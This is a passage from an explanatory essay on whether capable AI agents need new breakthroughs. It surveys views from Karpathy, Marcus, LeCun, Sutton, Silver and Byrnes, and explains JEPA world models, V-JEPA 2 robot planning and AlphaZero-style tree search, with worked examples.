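Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, told Patel in October 2025 that making agents work properly would take about a decade. He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, were poor at operating a computer, and forgot what users told them. He thought these problems were all solvable but difficult. He had learned from self-driving that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. On this account, capable agents do not require a breakthrough, and no single discovery would remove much of the work.

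Some of the problems on his list soon eased. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically had worked since. He didn't attribute the change to any new idea. The improvement supports his view that the problems are solvable more than it supports his estimate of how long they will take to solve. It was also in programming, where a program can check the results, and it did nothing about the problem of forgetting.

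The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been listing missing pieces for longer. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit manipulation of symbols, for large stores of prior knowledge, for better reasoning, and for internal models of a system's situation. He has since cited invented facts and failures on unfamiliar problems as signs that scaling doesn't provide these things. Modern agents run code and query databases, which are symbolic tools, and Marcus counts this as a vindication. His opponents see it as the language model learning to use one more tool. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he too is interested in hybrids, and gave AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as examples. Whether the first piece on Marcus's list is still missing depends on whether symbolic tools in the harness can make up for what the model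 itself lacks.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for agents, also forecasts slow progress, but for a different reason. In 2025 he argued that each major ability AI had gained so far had come with a very large increase in computation, and that several were still to come, including staying coherent over long tasks. Computation can't keep growing at its recent rate much beyond 2030, because it would take up too much of the world economy. He therefore expected the full automation of remote work to take decades. His argument requires only that several abilities are missing and that each needs a large increase in computation, not that any of them is mysterious. However, new developments could weaken it more easily than the other arguments, and agents have since improved most visibly at long tasks.

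The forum list of six unsolved problems is the most pessimistic of these. Its author says that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to defend now. The list's example of hierarchical planning is breaking "make a sandwich" into getting bread, walking to the kitchen and stepping over the cat. A coding agent does something similar, though unreliably, when it splits a feature into parts, and the parts into edits and tests. The author has a stronger case for doubting that anyone can predict how long the research will take, since researchers were already publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s.

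At least until recently, most researchers thought something was missing. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

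This result doesn't establish that AI needs a breakthrough, although people often cite it in support of that view. Respondents who thought one idea was missing would have given the same answer as those who thought twenty were. The wording also leaves open whether "current approaches" included training reasoning models by RL, which was then only months old. The survey is good evidence of what academics thought in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about what is missing today. Nearly all the agents now in use came out after respondents answered, and several of them do things that many experts doubted scaling would achieve.

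### Whether the gaps are separate

The number of gaps matters a great deal if they are independent. Suppose researchers work on all of them at once, and each gap takes five years on average to close, with the same chance of closing each year.

| Independent gaps | Chance of closing all within five years | Average time to close all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 5 years |
| 2 | 40% | 7.5 years |
| 6 | 6% | about 12 years |

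The result has to wait until the last gap is closed, so adding gaps delays it even when researchers can work on all of them at once. The five-year average is invented, but the comparison between rows doesn't depend much on it. If all six gaps have the same cause, the first row applies regardless of how many gaps are listed.

Four of the forum's six problems could come from an agent's failure to draw the right lesson from a single correction. For example, an agent working through the insurer's backlog rejects a claim for a burst pipe because the policy excludes leaks. A supervisor overrules it and explains that the exclusion covers only leaks that develop slowly. A new employee would apply the distinction to boilers and roofs that same afternoon. Suppose the agent instead needs a hundred such corrections to learn the rule for pipes, which is poor data efficiency. It then gets the next claim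 wrong because the customer described the leak oddly, which is unreliability. It also fails to apply the rule to roofs, which is poor generalisation, and does not improve over the month, which is a lack of continual learning.

The other two gaps, hierarchical planning and learning from video, may also amount to one. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a model able to generate realistic video has some intuitive grasp of physics, which makes it a step towards a world model. He also said that systems need world models to plan over long periods in the real world. If he is right, the six gaps reduce to two, and his count of "one or two" is reasonable.

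The groups may overlap. When DeepMind built AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, RL from scratch failed, and the company first had to train it on 971,000 games played by humans. The trouble was partly with planning, though it looks like poor data efficiency. A player makes thousands of small moves before winning or losing, and a program that can't organise them into larger plans is unlikely to stumble on a win to learn from.

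One reason to treat the gaps as separate is forgetting. A network that drew the right lesson from every correction might still overwrite older skills as it stored the new one. Continual learning therefore contains at least two problems, and better generalisation solves only the first. Forgetting may be easier to solve. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

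"Poor generalisation" may describe these failures without identifying a common cause. If the phrase only means that models do badly on things unlike their training data, nearly every failure fits it. A dozen illnesses can all involve fever without one drug curing them all. Premise (b) needs a single method that would close the gaps, and giving the gaps one name doesn't show that such a method exists.

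The best evidence for premise (b) would be a change in training that improved several of the listed abilities at once, on tasks it had not targeted. Larger-scale pretraining did this between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is the best reason to think it could happen again. Results since then are less encouraging. The first round of RL on R1 helped mainly on the kinds of tasks DeepSeek had targeted. GPT-5 made a large gain on the ten-area measure in the RAND survey, but long-term memory lagged, so memory at least doesn't seem to improve automatically with the other abilities.

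Some of the listed gaps also don't stand in the way of a capable general agent. Very few jobs require inventing a game like Go, and most work at a computer doesn't depend on learning physics from video. The remaining gaps are learning on the job, planning over long periods and being consistent. In January 2025 Hassabis listed reasoning as something models lacked, but in April 2026 he specified "long-term reasoning". Gaps that are already shrinking under existing methods probably don't need a breakthrough. The gap in learning on the job, or continual learning, has not shrunk in the same way, since developers still freeze a model's parameters before they release it. It is also the gap that Hassabis, Tworek, Patel and Karpathy all name. Premise (b) is therefore most plausible as the narrow claim that learning on the job is the one gap that existing methods aren't closing.

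People draw up lists of missing pieces from the failures they can see, and a severe gap can hide others. In 2023, agents lost track of a goal after a few steps, so nobody could find out whether they would show good judgment over a month. An agent that learned from experience would work for longer and with less supervision, and might then fail in ways nobody has seen yet. The search for the missing pieces will at least be well funded, since 29 new research laboratories raised $23 billion in two years, according to Economist figures reported by Singh. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

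## The view that a different kind of learning system is needed

Most researchers who list missing pieces expect to add them to a language model. A smaller group would build the system around a different kind of learner and use a language model, if at all, only to let people talk to it. LeCun wants a system that learns how the world works mainly by watching it. Sutton and David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, want one that learns from the results of its own actions. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks the brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. All four accept premise (a), but only Byrnes treats the missing piece as a single discovery in the strict sense.

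### LeCun's world models

LeCun told Wired that language models are becoming really good at writing code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He objects that they learn from descriptions of the world, keep no lasting memory of what happens to them, and predict words instead of consequences. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end at a conference in July 2026.

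The obvious alternative, training a model to predict every pixel of the next video frame, wastes effort on details that can't be predicted. When a ball rolls under a tree on a windy day, the model has to guess how each leaf will move, even though only the ball's path is predictable.

To address this, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An encoder network turns an image or video clip into a representation, a long list of numbers. A predictor network then predicts the representation of something it hasn't seen. Because the two networks learn together, the encoder can drop unpredictable details and keep the ones that matter for what happens next. The survey *World Models* (2026) classes this as a move from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

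The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built at Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). They trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid some patches in each clip and trained a predictor to infer the encoder's representation of those patches from the visible ones. The training error was the sum of the absolute differences between the values in the predicted representation and those in the encoder's.

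With this method, the encoder could simply give every clip the same representation. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the researchers took the target representations from a second copy of the encoder, which changes slowly and which the training error cannot adjust directly.

The representation is "compressed" only in that it can leave out unpredictable detail. It contains about 360,000 numbers for one frame, while the colour image of that frame contains about 197,000.

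### Planning with V-JEPA 2

A model that has only watched videos can predict what will happen next but not how its own actions would change it. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame and an action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings had no labels for the operator's goal or whether the operator achieved it.

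To make the arm do something, the researchers gave it a picture of the result they wanted. The system then worked in a loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner generates hundreds of random candidate actions or sequences of actions, and the predictor works out where each would lead.
3. The planner keeps the candidates that end closest to the goal, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
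4. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

"Closest" means the smallest sum of absolute differences. If the goal were (4, 1), an action leading to (3, 1) would score 1 and an action leading to (1, 2) would score 4, so the arm would take the first. Because the arm replans after every action, a small mistake in one prediction doesn't ruin the whole attempt.

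The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory and compared the system with Octo, a 2024 model that learns by imitation. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
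| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but they are rough because each figure comes from twenty trials. Oddly, for instance, the arm picked up and placed a box more often than it grasped one in the separate grasping test.

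V-JEPA 2 also beat a planner built on Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. In one laboratory, the Cosmos planner never managed to pick up and place an object, and it took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many candidates. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every pixel is wasteful, at least for controlling a robot.

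The experiments provide much weaker evidence about planning over long periods. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. For the pick-and-place tasks, people did the hierarchical planning by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination. The system switched between these pictures after a set number of steps. Assran and colleagues say that as sequences get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

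### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue this work at AMI Labs, which announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the company had no product or research results at that point. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. It offered a useful gain in efficiency rather than a new ability, matching the best vision-language models of about 2 billion parameters on visual tasks with nearly three times fewer decoding operations.

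AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company "starts with fundamental research" and would not release a product in three months (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). By September, Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models and was one of the V-JEPA 2 researchers, would say only that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to a summary of a TechCrunch report in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

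LeCun has helped identify a flaw in the approach. JEPA models predict an average of the possible outcomes, according to HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, which describes a preprint he wrote with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku. Suppose a model predicts where a boat will land if it steers left across a river, and a hidden current carries the boat two metres further downstream than predicted. To work out where the boat would have landed had it steered right, the researchers take the model's prediction for steering right and add the same two metres. This works over short intervals but doesn't extend easily to long plans. The separate effects of steering and the current grow in proportion to time, while the interaction between them grows with the square of time and so is negligible at first.

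People who agree that AI needs world models disagree about how to build them. Pascale Fung of AMI argues that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate their predictions as images or video, according to *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* from the Chinese outlet 雷峰网. In November a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the result back into video. Its developers say this lets people check a prediction against what happens (WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026)).

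### Whether language models already have world models

The main objection to LeCun's programme is that language models may already have learned usable world models from text. In an early experiment in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network formed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. Othello is simple, but a modern coding agent that correctly predicts that a change will break a test must also have learned something about how the program behaves.

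LeCun's side can reply that text leaves out a lot. A language model can learn from books that a cup breaks when it falls, but not how wide to open a gripper to pick one up. Having a world model is also different from using it to compare actions before taking them. Tests of planning in language models try to measure the second ability.

This reply is strong for physical work and much weaker for work at a computer. An agent editing a program can run the tests, read the result and undo the change, so it often doesn't need to predict anything. It needs a prediction when an action is expensive or irreversible, such as sending a letter that refuses a customer's insurance claim. A world model could in principle help in such cases too. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that advocates suspect agents need a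 better model of cause and effect to break a goal like "launch in a new market" into steps. But nobody has shown that a model trained on video helps with this, and an insurer's claims department has no training data comparable to a million hours of video.

World models may also become parts of language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. If developers end up using world models this way, LeCun will have found something language models lacked rather than a replacement for them.

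The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be a system that took a goal in words, planned a long and unfamiliar task without pictures of the intermediate stages, and beat a language-model agent built with similar data and computation. The result would be directly relevant to capable general agents if the task involved office software. His case would be weaker if planning in representations stayed limited to a few steps as the models grew, or if language-model agents became reliable on month-long jobs without a separate world model.

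### Watching and acting

In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik set out a wider programme in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They argue that today's systems don't really learn for themselves, because engineers collect the data, choose the training method and decide when to move to the next stage.

One proposal distinguishes two kinds of learning. System A learns by observation, as an infant learns to recognise faces or a model learns from pretraining on text or video. System A copes well with enormous amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next, and it struggles to tell causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as a child learns to walk or a machine learns through reinforcement learning. System B can find solutions nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward.

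Each can make up for the other's weaknesses. When researchers used System A methods to turn the pixels of Atari games into a compact description, an RL agent that learned from this description did as well as one that received the game's state from hand-written code.

The new element is System M, a controller that would decide when to watch, when to act and which data to learn from. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, it would respond to signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors. The researchers propose to evolve it rather than design it by hand. They would run a population of simulated agents through whole lifetimes, keep the versions of System M whose agents learned fastest, and repeat this over millions of lifetimes. This would need faster-than-real-time simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour.

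Dupoux and colleagues offer this as a high-level roadmap and have not built the system. They name three roadblocks: researchers study the two kinds of learning separately, people still do the work of System M, and nobody has an effective way to build the whole system at scale. These roadblocks, one of which requires simulating something like evolution, fit premise (b) badly. The roadmap also suggests that LeCun would have a lot of research left to do even if JEPA succeeded completely, which counts against premise (d).

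### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". They argue that a system trained on human text inherits the limits of what people know. For example, a model trained on the writing of a thousand years ago would have explained the physical world in religious terms, and only testing ideas against the world, not more text from the same period, could have corrected it.

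Under their proposal, an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of handling separate conversations as current systems do. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a person's resting heart rate or an exam mark, whereas developers now often rely on someone's opinion of an answer. Tasting a cake is a better test of its recipe than reading the recipe. The agent could also develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

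The argument follows from an earlier essay by Sutton, "The Bitter Lesson". As The Decoder summarises it, the biggest advances have come from general methods that use massive computation and little built-in human knowledge. Many people cite the essay to support scaling language models. Sutton objects that the text these models train on is itself human knowledge, so a method that doesn't depend on it will eventually outperform them.

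Sutton's best-known contribution to RL, temporal-difference learning, shows how an agent can learn during a task instead of waiting for the end. The agent keeps an estimate of the total reward it can expect from each situation, and after every step it corrects the previous estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount × estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The discount is a number up to 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the insurer's agent gets a reward when a customer renews her policy, and its estimate for her case is 10. It asks her for a form she has already sent twice. She replies angrily, and the estimate for the new situation is 6. No reward has arrived yet, but with a step size of 0.1 and a discount of 1, the old estimate falls to 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 6 − 10) = 9.6. After enough cases like this, the agent learns to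 stop asking for forms it already has, without waiting for each renewal date. GRPO, by contrast, waits until an attempt is over and then gives every token in it the same credit.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. He says he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply processors for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September it hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind, and declined to comment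 further. The company's announcements about its staff, funding and processors are not evidence that its method works.

One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, now runs reinforcement learning (RL) at the company. In 2025 he, Silver and other researchers had a computer search for a new RL rule by testing candidates on populations of agents. The rule it found beat the hand-designed ones on Atari games. If this approach works outside games, a computer may be able to find the missing learning method.

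Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, in July with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, says the laboratory hopes to do this "one day". Sutton speaks of new ideas in the plural, so his support for premise (b) is doubtful at best.

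### What experience costs

Experience is slow and expensive to collect. A learner driver in Florida needs about 50 hours of supervised practice, as Transformer points out, while Waymo's robotaxi system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The system still sometimes drives in circles, and it can't do anything besides drive.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at questions during training. If each attempt had been a ten-minute telephone call to a customer, making the calls one after another would have taken about a century. A thousand copies of the agent could have made them in five or six weeks, but the insurer would have needed millions of customers willing to talk to an agent that was still learning.

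Simulation is the usual solution to this. Silver's most famous programs, AlphaZero and MuZero, learned board games by playing against themselves, which requires only computation. But Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must always keep updating its approximations from real experience. If they're right, simulation will not work for most jobs, and agents will have to learn much more from each real event than current ones do.

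The other way to reduce an agent's early mistakes is to start from human data. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked on, needed human games to get started. An agent that has read the insurer's manuals will make far fewer misguided telephone calls. But the large laboratories already build language models that improve through RL, so starting from human data gives up much of what makes Ineffable's programme different. The remaining difference is the requirement that the agent never stop learning, which is the continual-learning gap on Hassabis's list.

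The test of the stronger version of the view is whether an agent trained on little or no human text can become good at practical work that has no accurate simulator, using an amount of experience that a business could afford. Success at another game would be weak evidence. A deployed agent that kept improving for months, by more than its written notes could explain, would support the weaker version. If pretrained models continued to beat learners that start from scratch on the same budget, as they did in StarCraft II, human data would look necessary rather than just temporarily useful.

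### Byrnes's simple algorithm

Byrnes thinks the human brain is proof that a system can learn almost anything from modest amounts of experience. He explained how he thinks the brain does this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and applied that account to language models in *Foom & Doom* (2025).

He divides the brain into two parts. The larger one, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the volume, learns from scratch. Like an untrained neural network, it has an innate structure but produces nothing useful until it has learned something. The smaller part, mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains what evolution wired in, such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people, and it supplies the rewards. The learning part builds a predictive model of the world, uses it to think through possible actions, and comes to favour those that lead to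 reward. His theory combines LeCun's world model with Sutton's reinforcement learning, but he thinks one compact algorithm accounts for most of the brain's ability.

One reason to believe that the brain has a general learning system is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, and its regions can take on new functions. In people blind from an early age, reading Braille activates areas that normally process vision. Another reason is that people are good at things evolution could not have prepared them for, such as writing software or designing rockets. A brain made only of special-purpose mechanisms would have none for these tasks, so a general system must have learned them.

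The size of the genome also supports this view. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body, while the brain alone has roughly a hundred trillion connections. That is too little space to list what an adult knows, so the genome must contain instructions for learning it.

Byrnes argues that language models lack this algorithm and instead get their abilities from pretraining, which turns what people have written directly into behaviour. A model trained on a million proofs, for example, writes things like proofs. Brains cannot turn input directly into behaviour, so a child who hears a sentence still has to learn by practice how to say it. In his view, language models reproduce the products of human learning without having the process that created them. People invented farming, mathematics and engineering without existing texts to imitate, and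 he doubts that language models could build up new knowledge in that way for long.

If Byrnes is right, all four premises become easier to state. Today's systems lack one thing, the algorithm, and more text would not supply it. A general learner would not need a further breakthrough for each kind of work, just as the same brain can train as a surgeon or an accountant, and Byrnes expects the transition to be very fast. In his version, a few researchers with a modest program could overtake everything built on language models, whereas in Hassabis's version a breakthrough in continual learning would repair a nearly complete system. Premise (c) is the hardest to support, since neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without finding the algorithm.

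Temporal-difference learning is an encouraging precedent, because it is an important part of how the brain learns and can be written in one line. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto described it mathematically in the 1980s, and Transformer notes that this was years before anyone realised the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

The brain's algorithm as a whole may be much more complicated. The human genome's 750 megabytes are too little to store a lifetime's knowledge, but they would make a very large computer program, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to fill it with useful tricks. Newborn babies look longer at face-like patterns within minutes of birth, so they don't start from nothing. Dupoux and colleagues propose evolving System M, the controlling part, over millions of simulated lives, which implies that they don't expect anyone to write it down in a few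 pages.

Byrnes can answer that his theory predicts innate preferences and places them in the brainstem and hypothalamus. A large 2023 survey of human brain cells by Siletti and colleagues gives this some support. They sorted the cells into more than 3,000 types and found especially high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem. But the number of cell types is only an indirect measure of how complicated an algorithm is. Under Byrnes's theory, engineers would also have to replace the hard-wired part as well as find the learning algorithm, because a learner with the right algorithm and the wrong rewards might understand the world very well and still be useless as a claims handler.

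The clearest support for Byrnes would be a short program that learned several unrelated skills with the same settings, from about as much experience as a person needs and without human examples to copy. Even a crude version that worked in simple environments would be important, because current methods need either far more data or a human demonstration. Evidence that different regions of the cortex depend on substantially different learning rules would count against his view. So would language-model agents that worked on a problem for months and kept adding to a body of new ideas, which he thinks imitation cannot sustain.

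## What search adds, from board games to language models

In board games, computers have used search to go beyond what people could teach them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Results like this are a large part of why people in 2023 and 2024 thought search was the one thing language models lacked.

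### How AlphaZero searches

Later in 2017 DeepMind generalised the program into AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, as a first guess at which moves are good. It also outputs a value, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities let the search concentrate on fewer moves, and the value lets it evaluate positions without playing every line to the end.

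The program could simply play the network's favourite move. Instead it uses the network to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
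2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position and the probability of each move from it.
4. Back up. The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value.

The score in the first step is:

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, and P is the network's probability for the move. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Q favours moves that have led to high-value positions so far, while the rest of the formula favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

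Suppose a position has two legal moves, c is 1 and N is 12:

- Move A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and n = 10, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.46 ÷ 11 = 0.69.
- Move B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.4 and n = 2, so it scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 3.46 ÷ 3 = 0.86.

The program explores B, although A has done better so far, because it has rarely tried B. If this leads to a position with a value of only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.66. A now scores 0.70, so the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

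In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and lost none. Its network let it concentrate on a few promising lines. The researchers also suggest that AlphaZero benefited from averaging its estimates over many positions, because errors tend to cancel out in an average. A conventional engine instead assumes that each side will choose its best move, so the largest error in its estimates can determine what it plays.

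AlphaZero also searches during training, running 800 rounds for every move. The search usually finds a better move than the network does alone, so training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

### How much search helped in games

Without search, the network in the final version of AlphaGo Zero already had an Elo rating of 3,055, only slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.) When it searched for five seconds a move, its rating was 5,185, well above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol.

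Training can replace some of this search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, so a program that had needed to examine 300 positions per move would need only 20. Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training. One explanation is that search only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training must prepare the network for every position it might meet.

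A developer pays for training once but for search at every move, so a developer whose product has millions of users has a strong reason to invest in training. But Hex is a simple game, and the rate at which training can replace search there may not apply to office work.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, worked without being given the rules. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it learned its own abstract model of the game and searched within it. Like LeCun's planner, MuZero works with an internal representation, from which it predicts rewards, values and likely moves rather than what the board or screen will look like.

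In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested altered versions of MuZero to find out where its search mattered. The eight tasks included 9×9 Go, two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling several simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

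| Where MuZero used deeper search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To work out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and also when playing after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban.

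Search also did little to help MuZero in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained it on a few mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested it on new ones. Even when it searched with a perfect simulator of the game, its performance levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. When they made it examine every move equally, instead of favouring those the network preferred, its performance collapsed. The network's value estimates were probably poor for moves it seldom made, so the search chose moves that the network had overestimated. An agent that searches over unusual actions in a real workplace could have the same problem.

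A network can also learn to play very well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion examples. To play, the transformer rates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved about as many chess puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 rounds of search. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game reaches positions that were not in the training data.

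The transformer still relied on search indirectly, because Stockfish had used search to produce the examples it learned from. Producing them would have taken a single machine about 24 years of continuous calculation. The transformer was also weaker against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299 against bots, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that produced the examples. Ruoss and colleagues also measured what search added to networks trained by self-play. With 400 rounds of search, AlphaZero's rating in their tournament rose from 1777 to 2470, and that of Leela Chess Zero, a program based on it, rose from 2292 to 2858.

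### Four conditions that games meet

Board games suit search for four reasons:

- Known consequences. The program knows exactly what position each move leads to.
- A reliable evaluation. The rules say who has won, and a network can learn from millions of finished games to judge unfinished ones.
- A short list of moves. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, and a Go position has at most 362.
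- Freedom to undo. The program can try a move in its search and take it back at no cost.

MuZero relaxed the first condition by learning to predict consequences, but it still needed a game it could play over and over again.

Suppose an agent has to buy a train ticket online for someone who wants to be in Leeds by ten. The page has only a few buttons, so the agent can easily list its possible moves. But it can't be sure what each button does, because "Continue" might bring up a seat map, a higher price or a message that the train is full. It also has no reliable way to judge a half-finished purchase. A basket with a ticket for the wrong Tuesday looks almost the same as one with the right ticket, and only the traveller knows whether a direct train is worth another £20. The agent can go back until it pays, but cancelling after that may cost a fee or the whole fare.

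Search is harder to apply to writing an email than to playing a board game. An AI agent that writes to an insurer's customer about a rejected claim has an enormous number of possible emails to choose from, can't predict the reply, has no reliable score for tact, and can't take the email back once the customer has read it.

| Condition | Chess | Editing a program | Buying a ticket | Emailing a customer |
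|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known consequences | Yes | Yes, by running it | Partly | No |
| Reliable evaluation | Yes | Where good tests exist | Weak | No |
| Short list of moves | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Freedom to undo | Yes | Yes | Until payment | No |

The table may help explain why agents have become more useful for programming than for most office work. It also suggests that an agent often can't know whether a step will succeed until it tries it, and *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) makes the same point. The paper recommends checking the result after each step and changing the plan if necessary. This is good advice when mistakes are easy to fix, but it doesn't help with the letter to the customer.

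In written problems, by contrast, researchers can treat each sentence of reasoning as a move, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) does. The next state is completely predictable because it is the old text plus one sentence, and the program can delete a sentence as easily as it adds one. Reasoning therefore meets the first and last conditions, but it lacks a short list of sentences to choose from and a reliable way to judge an unfinished argument.

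### Early attempts with language models

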